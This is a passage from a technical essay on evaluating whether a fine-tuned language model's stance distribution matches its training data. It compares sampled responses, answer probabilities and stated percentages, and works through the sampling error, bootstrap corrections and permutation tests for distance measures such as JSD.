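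A simple programming error is also possible here, which is to apply the softmax to the letters' probabilities instead of their log-probabilities. Applying it to the log-probabilities divides each letter's probability by the total, whereas applying it to the probabilities turns (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) into (0.43, 0.29, 0.29). *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes this second formula to earlier work and warns that it pushes small probabilities toward equal shares. In the refusal example, it would give each of the three stances almost exactly a third.

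### Ratings against open-ended answers

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) applied both readouts to the same models and questions. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by detaining people without charge, and translated them into seven other languages. Eleven models rated the restrictions on a five-point scale from "strongly reject" to "strongly endorse".

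For the rating (Likert) format, the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5. When a service didn't provide these probabilities, they drew ten answers at temperature 1. For the open-ended format, they drew five written responses at temperature 0.6, and GPT-4.1 placed each on the same scale. They computed the JSD between the two distributions for every model and language. The two formats agreed poorly for Llama 3.3 70B in all the languages, but agreed well for Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B. For Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, agreement was worst in English.

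On 20 of the English scenarios, four human raters averaged 2.86. Llama 4 Maverick averaged about 3.1 in the rating format and 3.7 in open-ended answers, so it endorsed the restrictions more when it wrote at length. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed them less at length, dropping from 3.0 to 2.3. Because the two models shifted in opposite directions, no fixed correction could convert scores from one format to the other.

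Samway and colleagues stress that no model differed significantly from the humans in the rating format, while nine of eleven did in the open-ended one. Statistical significance is a poor guide here, since Mistral Medium 3 was further from the humans in its ratings (0.39 points) than in its open-ended answers (0.28), yet only the smaller difference was significant. Averaged over the models, the absolute difference was still about twice as large for open-ended answers (0.44) as for ratings (0.22), so models probably do differ more from humans in the open-ended format.

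It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the format itself. The temperature also differed, and in the single-token example above, lowering it from 1 to 0.6 produced a total variation of 0.16. The open-ended readout also adds the judge's errors. On 100 responses, GPT-4.1 chose the same point on the scale as one human annotator 80% of the time and as another 62%, while the two annotators agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Most disagreements were by a single point, but JSD does not depend on how far apart the points are. Sampling open-ended answers at temperature 1 and also computing the Wasserstein distance would have separated some of these causes.

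Other evidence is mixed. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a study of values in open models, which found a median rank correlation of only 0.04 between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text completions. They also cite Moore and colleagues, who found models relatively consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If the fine-tuning data are conversations, sampled text should be the main measurement. Answer probabilities take little compute and can supplement it once an evaluator has compared the two on some of the prompts.

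### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator can still list the options and read the probability of each option's letter after the reasoning ends. But these probabilities depend on the reasoning, and when it supports one option, the model gives nearly all the probability to that option's letter.

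*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates this with models that answer questions about images. The models reasoned through and answered 200 mathematical problems, then did so again with all their earlier output still in context. After one round, the answers' probabilities were close to 1. The paper argues that a single chain of reasoning has a weaker form of the same effect, even if it never states the answer in advance. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes the process as a sequence of answer distributions, one for each point in the chain, so the measured distribution also depends on the point the evaluator chooses.

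To get the model's own distribution, we have to average over chains. Let P(z|x) be the probability that the model writes chain z in response to prompt x, and P(s|x, z) the probability that it then answers with stance s. The probability of both happening is the product of the two. Since the model can reach stance s through any chain, we add up the products:

P(s|x) = Σ P(z|x) P(s|x, z), where the sum runs over all chains z.

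*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives this formula and notes that the result differs from the probability of the answer without any reasoning, so an evaluator who switches off the reasoning to save time measures a different quantity. There are too many possible chains to list, but *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) writes the sum as an average over chains drawn from the model. An evaluator can estimate this average by sampling some chains at temperature 1, reading the answer probabilities after each, and taking the mean.

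Suppose that 60% of a model's chains end in support, 20% in neutrality and 20% in opposition, and that after each chain the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to that chain's conclusion and 0.01 to each of the other two stances.

| What the evaluator reads | Result | Total variation from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting chain | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.38 |
| One neutral chain | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.78 |
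| Average over all chains | (0.592, 0.204, 0.204) | 0.01 |

The model matches the stances in its training data almost perfectly, but any single chain makes it look either extremely committed to one stance or undecided. The average has to be over probabilities, because averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling would give (0.76, 0.12, 0.12) instead.

Greedy decoding doesn't help, because it follows one chain and discards all the others, however probable they are (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). Methods that combine chains to improve accuracy are also unsuitable. A majority vote over many chains would give "support" every time. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) averages over sampled chains as above, but then raises the result to a power so that the best-supported answer dominates. This distorts the shares much as a low temperature does.

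If a service doesn't provide probabilities, the evaluator can sample one answer per chain and count the answers. In this example, each chain nearly determines its answer, so reading the probabilities instead would lower the variance of the estimated support by less than 7%, and the money is better spent on more chains.

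## Distributions the model states, and why the three readouts disagree

An evaluator can also ask the model for percentages. The prompt gives a question and its answer options, asks how the answers are distributed, and specifies an output format. The model then writes something like "support 60%, neutral 20%, oppose 20%", which researchers call a verbalised distribution. It takes one response per question, with no classifier or access to the model's probabilities, so it is the easiest of the three readouts to collect. In the best-known comparison, it also came closest to real surveys. It is still a poor measure of fidelity, because the percentages may describe public opinion rather than the model's own answers.

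### Percentages and strings of letters

The percentages a model states need a little cleaning. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, asked each model three times and averaged the results. They rescaled percentages that didn't add up to 100 and discarded unusable responses. Some smaller models often refused to answer or ignored the requested format, so an evaluator should report how many questions produced a usable distribution.

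Meister and colleagues also tested a variant in which the model writes a string of 30 sampled answers, such as ABBBAAB and so on, and the evaluator counts the letters. This looks like drawing 30 responses, but the model writes each letter after the ones before it, so the probability of the string is

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x₃₀ | x₁, …, x₂₉).

The letters in one string are not independent of each other, unlike draws from 30 separate conversations. A model can write exactly 18 As, 6 Bs and 6 Cs, which matches the running example, while 30 independent draws from (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) would produce those counts only about 3% of the time. Because a string can match the distribution more closely than random samples usually would, it makes more sense to treat it as a stated distribution in another notation than as a set of samples.

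### Scores against surveys

In the biased-coin test, the answer probabilities failed to match the bias given in the prompt, but the strings and the stated percentages came much closer. Meister and colleagues then repeated the comparison with human opinions, using 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 from international surveys, and ratings of 235 books by 346 people. The models had to answer as a particular group would, such as Democrats or the people of one country. Half of the prompts only named the group, and the other half also gave its real answers to five similar questions.

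The table shows the mean total variation distance from the real answers. Treating all options as equally likely would score 0.363.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | Claude Opus | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| String of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.325 | 0.309 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 | – | – |
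| Answer probabilities, temperature fitted | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 | – | – |

The answer probabilities did worse than the uniform guess for every model that provided them. Meister and colleagues attribute this partly to the models putting nearly all the probability on one or two options. In the running example, a model with (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) correctly gives the most common answer the highest probability, but its distance is 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a uniform guess.

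For the last row, the researchers chose the temperature that brought the probabilities closest to the real answers, separately for each dataset and type of prompt. Getting GPT-4's 0.273 therefore required the same answers that it was scored against. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the options, though, so GPT-4's probabilities must have ranked the options fairly well to end up so far below 0.363.

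Llama's score of 0.469 at the best temperature is puzzling, because a high enough temperature makes all options equally likely, which would score 0.363. Perhaps the search didn't extend to very high temperatures, or some options had a recorded probability of zero, which no temperature can raise.

Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows the knowledge-to-simulation gap and define it as

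(distance of the string) / (distance of the stated percentages) − 1.

The gap for GPT-4 was 0.278/0.229 − 1, or 21%. Across models, it ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Claude Opus. The researchers think this means a model can have information about a distribution without being able to sample from it. They advise people who simulate surveys to ask the model for the percentages, then sample from them with an ordinary random number generator.

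The gap is easy to misread when it is used as a score for comparing models. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap because its stated percentages were the worst of the five, while its strings were only third best. Claude Opus has the largest gap and the best stated percentages. A gap of zero also wouldn't show that the two readouts agree. If a model's string had the distribution of model A and its stated percentages had that of model B, both would be 0.20 from the dataset and the gap would be zero.

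### Newer models, and models trained on human behaviour

All five of those models date from 2024 or earlier. In BehaviorBench, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 17 models, including some from July 2026, on nine tasks based on economic games and a personality questionnaire. They obtained the sampled distribution by repeatedly asking a model to make one person's choice and pooling the answers, and the stated distribution by asking it once how the whole population would choose. Most general-purpose models did better when they stated the distribution, which agrees with the earlier result.

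Four of the 17 models had further training on human behaviour. Centaur was trained on psychology experiments, two versions of Socrates on social science surveys, and OSim on conversations and role-play. Here are their Wasserstein distances on two of the nine tasks, together with those of three general models. The games use a 0 to 100 scale and the questionnaire items a 1 to 5 scale.

| | Games, sampled | Games, stated | Questionnaire, sampled | Questionnaire, stated |
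|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.2 | 10.5 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Centaur 70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Socrates 14B | 20.0 | 10.2 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Socrates 8B | 26.4 | 9.4 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| OSim 8B | 21.9 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

One of the games shows why sampling does so badly. In it, the player decides how to divide $100 with a stranger. Eleven of the 20 models Huang and colleagues sampled are exactly the same distance from the human answers, 25.8, so all eleven almost certainly gave the same answer nearly every time. A model that answers this way can still state that people's choices vary.

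Sampling works better when the prompts vary. In one task, the model predicts one of a real person's answers to the questionnaire from that person's other answers. Twelve of the 13 general models came closer to the human distribution on this task when sampled than when asked for percentages. The readouts therefore disagree partly because their prompts differ in content.

Huang and colleagues report that the models trained on behaviour tend to do better when sampled than when they state the distribution, the reverse of the general models. This is clearest for Centaur, which ranked second when sampled and last when stating, and did worse when stating on all nine tasks. Their tables don't support the claim for the other three behavioural models, which did better when stating in 14 of 27 combinations of model and task and better when sampled in 13. Qwen3 4B, a small general model, is split about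 as evenly, with stating ahead on five of the nine tasks. Size might therefore explain the result for the three smaller behavioural models as well as training does.

Centaur's failure also has more than one possible explanation. It was trained on individual choices, which are very different from a request for a population's percentages. It may have lost some ability to handle unfamiliar requests, since it answered only 38% of a set of economics contest questions correctly, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size. A poor stated distribution can mean that the information is missing or that the model is bad at this kind of question, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

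The two readouts' rankings of all 17 models correlate at 0.51. Huang and colleagues conclude that the readouts largely measure a shared capability. That may be fair for a benchmark that ranks models, but the correlation is much too low for one readout to substitute for the other when evaluating a single model.

### Correcting a readout with real answers

If each readout's errors are systematic, it should be possible to learn and remove them. Kambhatla and colleagues tried this with 15 models and three surveys. They compared stated percentages with sampling five answers to the same prompt and with sampling one answer to each of five rewordings. For every combination of survey, model, readout and type of prompt, they fitted a regression that predicts the share of people who chose an option from the share the model gave it. Then they rescaled the predicted shares to add up to 1.

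The scores below are similarities of the kind used with OpinionQA, given as percentages and averaged over five models and the three surveys. The prompts in these runs didn't mention any demographic group.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 80.1 | 85.1 |
| Five answers to one prompt | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Five rewordings | 64.1 | 84.6 |

The correction raised similarity by an average of 16.3% across settings, and one to ten example distributions were usually enough to fit it. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the readouts. In a smaller test with four Llama models, corrected answer probabilities gave the best match in 10 of 24 settings. This is consistent with the effect of temperature scaling on GPT-4's answer probabilities, and suggests that the main problem with answer probabilities is that they are too concentrated.

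The correction is less powerful than the table suggests. The regression adjusts each option's share separately, so two options with equal shares get equal corrected shares. It can flatten or sharpen a distribution, but it couldn't turn model A's distribution, with 0.40 on both support and neutral, into the dataset's. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores are exactly 80.3, although they come from four different models and all three readouts. The simplest explanation is that the regression predicted the same share for every option, regardless of the model's answers. A uniform guess often scores about that much.

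An evaluator who fitted the correction to the dataset's stance shares would remove the difference that the fidelity measurement is meant to detect. Fitting it to other measurements of the same model avoids this problem. For example, an evaluator could collect many written responses to 50 prompts, label their stances carefully, and learn how the model's answer probabilities on those prompts relate to the labeled stances. The corrected probabilities would then substitute for written responses on the remaining prompts, with less sampling and labeling.

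### A survey is a different target from a dataset

All of these studies score models against people. Pretraining data contain polls, articles about polls and political arguments, so a model can give a decent estimate of how Americans answer a question even if its own answers are very different. People can also estimate opinions they don't share. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate the distributions for the OpinionQA and book questions. Their average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. A worker's estimate that 55% of Democrats support a policy shows what the worker believes about Democrats, but not whether the worker supports the policy.

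The estimates also have the faults one would expect of guesses about other people. When Meister and colleagues told models to answer as Democrats about how likely they were to read a given book, 13% of the answers were "very unlikely", compared with 33% among real Democrats.

The readout that matches surveys best is not necessarily the best measure of the model's own opinions. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) studied which countries' opinions language models hold, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They used stated percentages to represent each model's opinions because Meister and colleagues had found that this readout outperformed the others, but that finding was about imitating a group named in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1's stated percentages had a similarity of 0.897 to the United States and 0.786 to Egypt.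 That could mean that the model's opinions are more American than Egyptian, or that it assumes an American public when a question doesn't name one. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a Chinese person raised its similarity to China from 0.835 to 0.895, so the stated percentages depend on whom the model takes the question to be about.

The SFT loss doesn't constrain stated percentages or option letters if no response in the dataset contains them. A model can therefore answer in exactly the dataset's proportions and still state a different distribution.

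Suppose 55% of the public supports a policy, 25% is neutral and 20% opposes it, and a model states these figures correctly. A developer fine-tunes one copy of the model on the running example's dataset and another on a dataset with the shares reversed. Both copies learn their data perfectly but still state the public's figures.

| | Dataset | Sampled text | Distance | Stated percentages | Distance |
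|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0 | (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.05 |
| Second copy | (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) | (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) | 0 | (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.40 |

Both copies are perfect, but judged by the stated percentages, the first looks like an excellent match and the second looks like a failure. The 0.05 only shows that the first dataset's opinions happen to be close to the public's.

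The wording of the request can help a little. "How would people answer this?" is about the public, and "How were the answers in your training examples distributed?" is about the dataset. "If I asked you this 100 times, how often would you support it?" is about the model's behaviour, which is what fidelity concerns. An evaluator who uses stated percentages at all should use this last wording, though the model's reply may still not be based on its actual behaviour.

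### Can a fine-tuned model describe what it learned?

Models may still be able to report their learned proportions, because a model uses the same parameters to answer questions and to describe itself. If fine-tuning strengthens a general tendency to favour a policy, that tendency could affect both its answers and its self-descriptions. I expect self-reports to be more accurate for a dataset that always takes one side than for one with a 60/20/20 split.

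 A single example shows which side to take, but no single example contains a proportion.

The best evidence in favour comes from arithmetic. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers. They measured the percentage of answers GPT-3 got right on each type of addition or subtraction problem, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of its answers, each followed by the percentage for that problem type. This percentage is a frequency in the model's own behaviour, much like a stance share.

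They then tested the model on new types of problems. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the mean squared error of its stated confidence was 0.220. A constant confidence, chosen to do best on the training data, would have scored 0.341. On multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155 and the constant 0.153, so its reports there were no better than the constant. Lin and colleagues also suspect that the model stated only percentages that had appeared in its training data.

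A model can therefore learn to report how often it does something, and the skill carries over to some new problems. But GPT-3 learned this from thousands of examples of correct reports. An ordinary fine-tuning dataset contains examples of the behaviour but no reports about it, which makes the skill much harder to learn.

The evidence on the other side is suggestive at best. Centaur reproduced human choices well when sampled but described them badly, as one would expect if a model's behaviour can differ from its description of that behaviour. However, Huang and colleagues asked it about a population, not about itself. They also fine-tuned two models on 649,394 examples, which improved the sampled distributions by 46% to 63%, but their table of stated distributions omits both models. The models fine-tuned on sports preferences are more relevant. Some of them gave a rating and then rejected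 it when asked to explain it, though those ratings were mostly extreme.

Together, these results suggest that training a model to answer in certain proportions isn't enough to show that it can report them, and that a correct report could come from knowledge of public opinion. An evaluator can test whether a particular model's reports reflect its behaviour by fine-tuning two copies on datasets with different proportions. For example, if the copies support a policy in 20% and 60% of their sampled responses, but state that they would support it 42% and 50% of the time, their behaviour differs by 40 points and their reports by 8. The reports therefore reflect a fifth of the difference in behaviour. Knowledge of public opinion can't explain the 8-point difference, since both copies started with the same knowledge.

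### Which readout answers which question

Suppose an evaluator applies all three readouts to one model trained on the running example. The sampled text gives (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the answer probabilities (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and the stated percentages (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). The total variation distances from the dataset are 0, 0.35 and 0.15. Each readout measures something different, so all three results could be correct.

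| Readout | What it measures | What biases it | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | The stances of written responses | Temperature, length limits, classifier errors | How often will users see each stance? |
| Answer probabilities | The model's choice from a list, at one point in its response | Order and labels of the options, refusals, preceding reasoning | Which option would the model pick in this format? |
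| Stated percentages | The model's description of a distribution | Knowledge of surveys, stereotypes, unclear reference to a population | What does the model report about people, or about itself? |
| String of answers | The same, written out as individual answers | All of the above, and the influence of earlier letters on later ones | Can the model write a realistic set of answers in one go? |

Sampled text remains the main measurement for a dataset of conversations, but the other two readouts can help find what went wrong. In the next table, "close" and "far" describe distance from the dataset.

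| Sampled text | Answer probabilities | Stated percentages | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | Close | The model matches its data, or did so before training | The same readouts on the original model |
| Close | Close | Far | The model answers in the right proportions but doesn't report them | Whether the request was about the model or about people |
| Close | Far | Close | The multiple-choice format distorts the answers | Every order of the options, and the total probability on them |
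| Close | Far | Far | The model learned the proportions only for written answers | The same, with other wordings of the request |
| Far | Close | Close or far | Decoding, refusals or classifier errors distort the sampled text, or the proportions don't carry over to written answers | New samples at temperature 1, with some labelled by hand |
| Far | Far | Close | The dataset resembles public opinion, and the model is describing the public | The stated percentages before fine-tuning |
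| Far | Far | Far | Training didn't instil the proportions | Whether the three readouts agree with one another |

The hypothetical model above belongs in the fourth row. In the last row, the diagnosis depends on whether the readouts agree. If all three give roughly (0.30, 0.50, 0.20), the model's stance distribution probably does differ from that of its data, and further training may correct it. If the three readouts differ widely, the problem may be in the prompts or the labels, and it is too early to attribute it to the training.

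Two readouts that agree aren't always independent evidence. Answer probabilities and stated percentages both use the evaluator's list of options. If the list leaves out a stance, both will miss it, and they may agree closely while only the sampled text is right.

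## Sampling error, averaging and the distance expected by chance

A model that has learned the running example perfectly will rarely get a distance of 0 from sampled text. Five of its responses match the dataset's shares of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) only if three support, one is neutral and one opposes, which happens 17% of the time. Every other outcome gives a positive distance. No distance is negative, so these errors can't cancel, and the average measured distance is above 0. With few responses, that average can be larger than the gap the evaluator is looking for.

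### How large the error is

For small differences, the JSD is roughly an eighth of the sum of squared differences between shares, each divided by the midpoint share. Suppose the dataset and the model have the same true share π(s) for every stance, and an evaluator labels n model responses and m dataset texts. The observed shares then have variances π(s)(1 − π(s))/n and π(s)(1 − π(s))/m. The samples are independent, so the variances add up, and the expected squared difference is π(s)(1 − π(s))(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by π(s), which is close to the midpoint, and summing over the k stances gives

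expected JSD ≈ ⅛ (1/n + 1/m) Σ (1 − π(s)) = (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m)/8 nats.

The last step holds because the shares add up to 1. For three stances, five model responses and a very large dataset, the formula gives 2 × (1/5)/8 = 0.05 nats, which is larger than Model A's true JSD of 0.027.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive the whole distribution of these chance values, for banks that need to know whether their borrowers' risk has changed. If nothing has changed, the measured JSD is approximately (1/n + 1/m)/8 times a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In their simulation with ten categories, the mean was 0.0023, which is what the formula gives for two samples of 1,000. (They state the sample size as 500, which would give 0.0045.)

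They also warn that the approximation needs an expected count of at least five in every category. With five responses, a stance with a true share of 20% has an expected count of one, so the 0.05 above is only a rough estimate. There are only 21 ways to divide five responses among three stances, so we can compute the JSD for each and weight it by its probability, which gives an exact average of 0.071.

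The next table gives the average distance measured for a perfect model when the dataset is very large. The Wasserstein distance is divided by the length of the scale, as before.

| Model responses | JSD, formula | JSD, exact | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.0083 | 0.0089 | 0.093 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
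| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| *Model A's true distance* | | *0.027* | *0.20* | *0.10* |

With five responses, the measured distance for a perfect model is, on average, larger than model A's true distance on all three measures. Quadrupling the number of responses cuts the JSD expected by chance to about a quarter, but only halves the other two distances.

These are averages, and a single measurement can be much higher. A chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds 5.99 one time in 20. With 30 responses, one in 20 perfect models would therefore have a JSD above 5.99/(8 × 30) = 0.025, which is almost as large as model A's true distance.

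Meister and colleagues measured the same effect on real survey questions. They drew 30 answers from the true human distribution and computed the total variation distance between the draws and that distribution. The distance averaged 0.115, which they call the discretisation error. This is the relevant comparison for models that wrote out a string of 30 answers, the best of which, GPT-4, scored 0.278.

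Subtracting the chance distance from the measured one works fairly well for JSD but not for total variation. Five responses from model A have an average JSD of 0.096, and subtracting 0.071 leaves about 0.025, close to the true 0.027. Thirty responses from model A have an average total variation distance of 0.23, and subtracting 0.093 leaves 0.14 instead of the true 0.20. This subtracts too much because sampling errors count in full only when the true difference between two shares is 0. When the shares really differ by 20 points, the errors make the measured difference too large about as often as too small, so they mostly cancel. If the letters in GPT-4's strings behaved like independent draws, one could conclude only that its true distance was between roughly 0.16 and 0.28.

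Sampling error from the dataset is usually easier to remove. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) ran its models on about 100 respondents per question but estimated the human distributions from the full surveys, so the human estimates added little noise.

### Average first or measure first

With many prompts, an evaluator can average the distributions and compute one distance, or compute a distance for each prompt and average those. Bhatia and colleagues use the first method, and Meister and colleagues use the second. The first method never gives a larger result than the second for total variation, Wasserstein distance or JSD.

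To see this for total variation, let pᵢ and qᵢ be the dataset's and the model's distributions on prompt i, and p̄ and q̄ their averages over N prompts. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so for every stance

|p̄(s) − q̄(s)| = |Σᵢ (pᵢ(s) − qᵢ(s))|/N ≤ Σᵢ |pᵢ(s) − qᵢ(s)|/N.

Summing over the stances and halving gives the result. The same argument works for the Wasserstein distance, with cumulative shares in place of shares. Both distances are jointly convex, which means that the distance between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the distances between their components.

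JSD needs one more step. For positive numbers aᵢ and bᵢ with totals a and b,

a ln(a/b) ≤ Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ).

This follows from ln z ≤ z − 1, the inequality behind the SFT result in the first section. With z = abᵢ/(aᵢb), the left side minus the right side is Σ aᵢ ln z, which is at most Σ (abᵢ/b − aᵢ) = a − a = 0. Setting aᵢ to pᵢ(s) and bᵢ to the midpoint share on prompt i, then summing over stances, shows that KL divergence from the midpoint is jointly convex. JSD is the average of two such divergences, so it is also jointly convex.

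The two results can be very far apart. Here are ten prompts that each have only one stance in the dataset and one in the model:

| Prompts | Dataset | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Support | Support |
| 3 and 4 | Support | Neutral |
| 5 and 6 | Support | Oppose |
| 7 and 8 | Neutral | Support |
| 9 and 10 | Oppose | Support |

Both columns average to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), so the distance between the averages is 0. But the model takes a different stance from the dataset on eight of the ten prompts, and the average total variation is 0.80.

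The rule fails for the square root of JSD, which many papers report. Suppose the dataset and the model are both always neutral on one prompt, while on another the dataset always supports and the model always opposes. The square roots are 0 and 0.833 nats, which average 0.416. The averaged distributions are (0.50, 0.50, 0) for the dataset and (0, 0.50, 0.50) for the model, and the square root of their JSD is 0.589. An evaluator who uses the square root therefore can't assume that the topic-level figure will be lower.

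The order of averaging also determines how much of the result is noise. Suppose a perfect model answers each of 50 prompts five times, and every prompt has the split of the running example. The average of the 50 JSDs is about 0.071, although the true distance is zero. Using 500 prompts would make this average more stable but wouldn't lower it. If the evaluator pools the 250 responses first, the JSD expected by chance falls to 0.001. A prompt-level comparison therefore needs many responses to each prompt, while a topic-level comparison gains more from additional prompts.

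### Resample prompts, not responses

The figure of 0.001 assumes that the 250 responses are independent draws from one distribution. In practice, the wording of a prompt influences the stance of the response, so the five responses to one prompt tend to agree. In the extreme case, where the prompt determines the stance, the 250 responses would contain no more information about the topic than 50. The standard error of a 60% share would then be √(0.24/50), or 6.9 percentage points, instead of 3.1 points for 250 independent responses.

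If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then K responses to each of N prompts are worth about

NK/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 250 responses are worth 83.

A bootstrap accounts for this without an estimate of ρ, provided it resamples whole prompts. The evaluator draws 50 prompts at random from the 50, allowing repeats, keeps all five responses to each, and recomputes the distance. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the distance depends on which prompts were in the test. Resampling single responses would break up the groups and make the confidence interval too narrow. Suh and colleagues similarly resample whole respondents in survey data, keeping all their answers, because one person's answers to different questions are correlated.

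Bootstrapped distances have a flaw of their own, which is that resampling adds sampling error to data that already contain some. DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, turn this into a correction. They wanted to know how much the words spoken in trials at London's Old Bailey differed between guilty and not-guilty verdicts. If resampling raises the JSD by some amount, they reason, the original sampling probably raised it by about as much, so the corrected value is

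2 × (measured JSD) − (average JSD of the resamples).

The method isn't available for KL divergence, because a resample can lose a category entirely and make the result infinite.

With 30 or more responses, the correction removes almost all of the error in the running example. With five responses, it is much less effective. For a perfect model, the measured JSD averages 0.0714 and the resampled JSD 0.1166, so the corrected value averages 2 × 0.0714 − 0.1166 = 0.0262, which is still about as large as model A's entire gap. A sample with no opposing responses can only produce resamples with none, so the bootstrap misses part of the error. Individual corrected values can be negative, and it's better to leave them negative when averaging, because setting them to 0 brings back some of the bias.

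### Is there a difference at all?

A permutation test checks whether chance alone could explain the measured distance. If the dataset and the model have several responses to the same prompts, the evaluator pools the responses to each prompt, randomly relabels them "dataset" or "model" while keeping the original number in each group, and recomputes the distance. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is the number of shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the measured one, plus 1, divided by 1,000.

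Most fine-tuning datasets have only one response per prompt and don't include the evaluator's prompts. In that case, it is safer to sample one response per prompt from the model too and shuffle across the whole topic. Five responses to the same prompt are correlated, so treating them as interchangeable with five separate training texts would make small p-values too common.

The chi-squared formula is quicker, but Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend permutation tests when some categories have few observations. Even with 200 observations in each sample, their chi-squared test at the 5% level gave false alarms up to 7.1% of the time for KL divergence, compared with about 4.3% for JSD. But the test detected a real change less often with JSD (27% of the time) than with KL (32%).

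A small p-value doesn't mean low fidelity, because even a gap of half a percentage point becomes significant with enough responses. With only five responses, a gap of 20 points usually won't be significant.

### A floor from the dataset itself

The evaluator can also get a reference value from the dataset itself. They split it at random into two halves, keeping responses to the same prompt in the same half, compute the distance between the halves, and average the result over many splits. This split-half distance measures how far apart two samples from the same source are. Unlike the formula, it reflects the effects of near-duplicate texts and inconsistent labels.

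When the dataset is split to estimate the distance expected by chance, the two parts should be about as large as the samples in the real comparison. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 relevant texts and the model has given 50 independent responses. Two halves of 500 texts each have an expected JSD of 0.001, but a perfect model would score about 0.005. Comparing random sets of 50 texts with the remaining 950 gives a better estimate.

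A model can also score below the split-half floor. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its human respondents into random halves 1,000 times and correlated the results across questions. For differences by ideology, the two halves correlated at only 0.35 with each other, while a model fine-tuned on survey data from 2024 correlated at 0.47 with a half. This is possible because the model's prediction has no sampling noise, while each half does. The same applies to distances. If an evaluator reads a perfect model's answer probabilities instead of sampling answers, the model's JSD from one half of the dataset will be about half the JSD between the two halves.

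Accounting for the floor can change which result looks worst. Suh and colleagues computed a separate floor for each demographic group by resampling respondents. Their fine-tuned Llama 2 model had a Wasserstein distance of 0.180 for Orthodox Christians, with a floor of 0.083, and 0.115 for people aged 65 and over, with a floor of 0.013. The distances exceed their floors by similar amounts, 0.097 and 0.102. Subtracting the floor is only a rough correction for this measure, but it leaves no clear evidence that the model predicts Orthodox Christians less well than the older group.

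*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* had a similar problem because some groups had as few as 15 respondents and others had 350. To find the five worst cases for each model, it ranked groups by the lower end of the bootstrap interval instead of the distance, so that small groups wouldn't top the list by chance. An evaluator who ranks topics by fidelity could do the same.

With 50 prompts, five responses to each and a correlation of 0.5, model A would have a measured JSD of about 0.030, a chance level of 0.003 and a corrected JSD of 0.027. The 95% interval would extend about 0.025 either side of the corrected value. The evaluator could be fairly confident that the model doesn't match its dataset, but couldn't tell whether the gap is trivial or about twice the estimate.

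### When the floor is high

Kostikova and colleagues compared labels for German parliamentary debates on migration from human annotators and from language models. For each passage with at least three human labels, they computed the share of annotators who chose each label. They did the same with the votes of three models, and compared these distributions with each other and with two reference values. For the human reference, they split the annotators at random and compared the two groups. For the other, they shuffled the models' labels across passages. These are the average total variation distances:

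| | Ten detailed labels | Four broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Humans against humans | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Three-model ensemble against humans | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Single models against humans | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Shuffled labels against humans | 0.75 | 0.59 |

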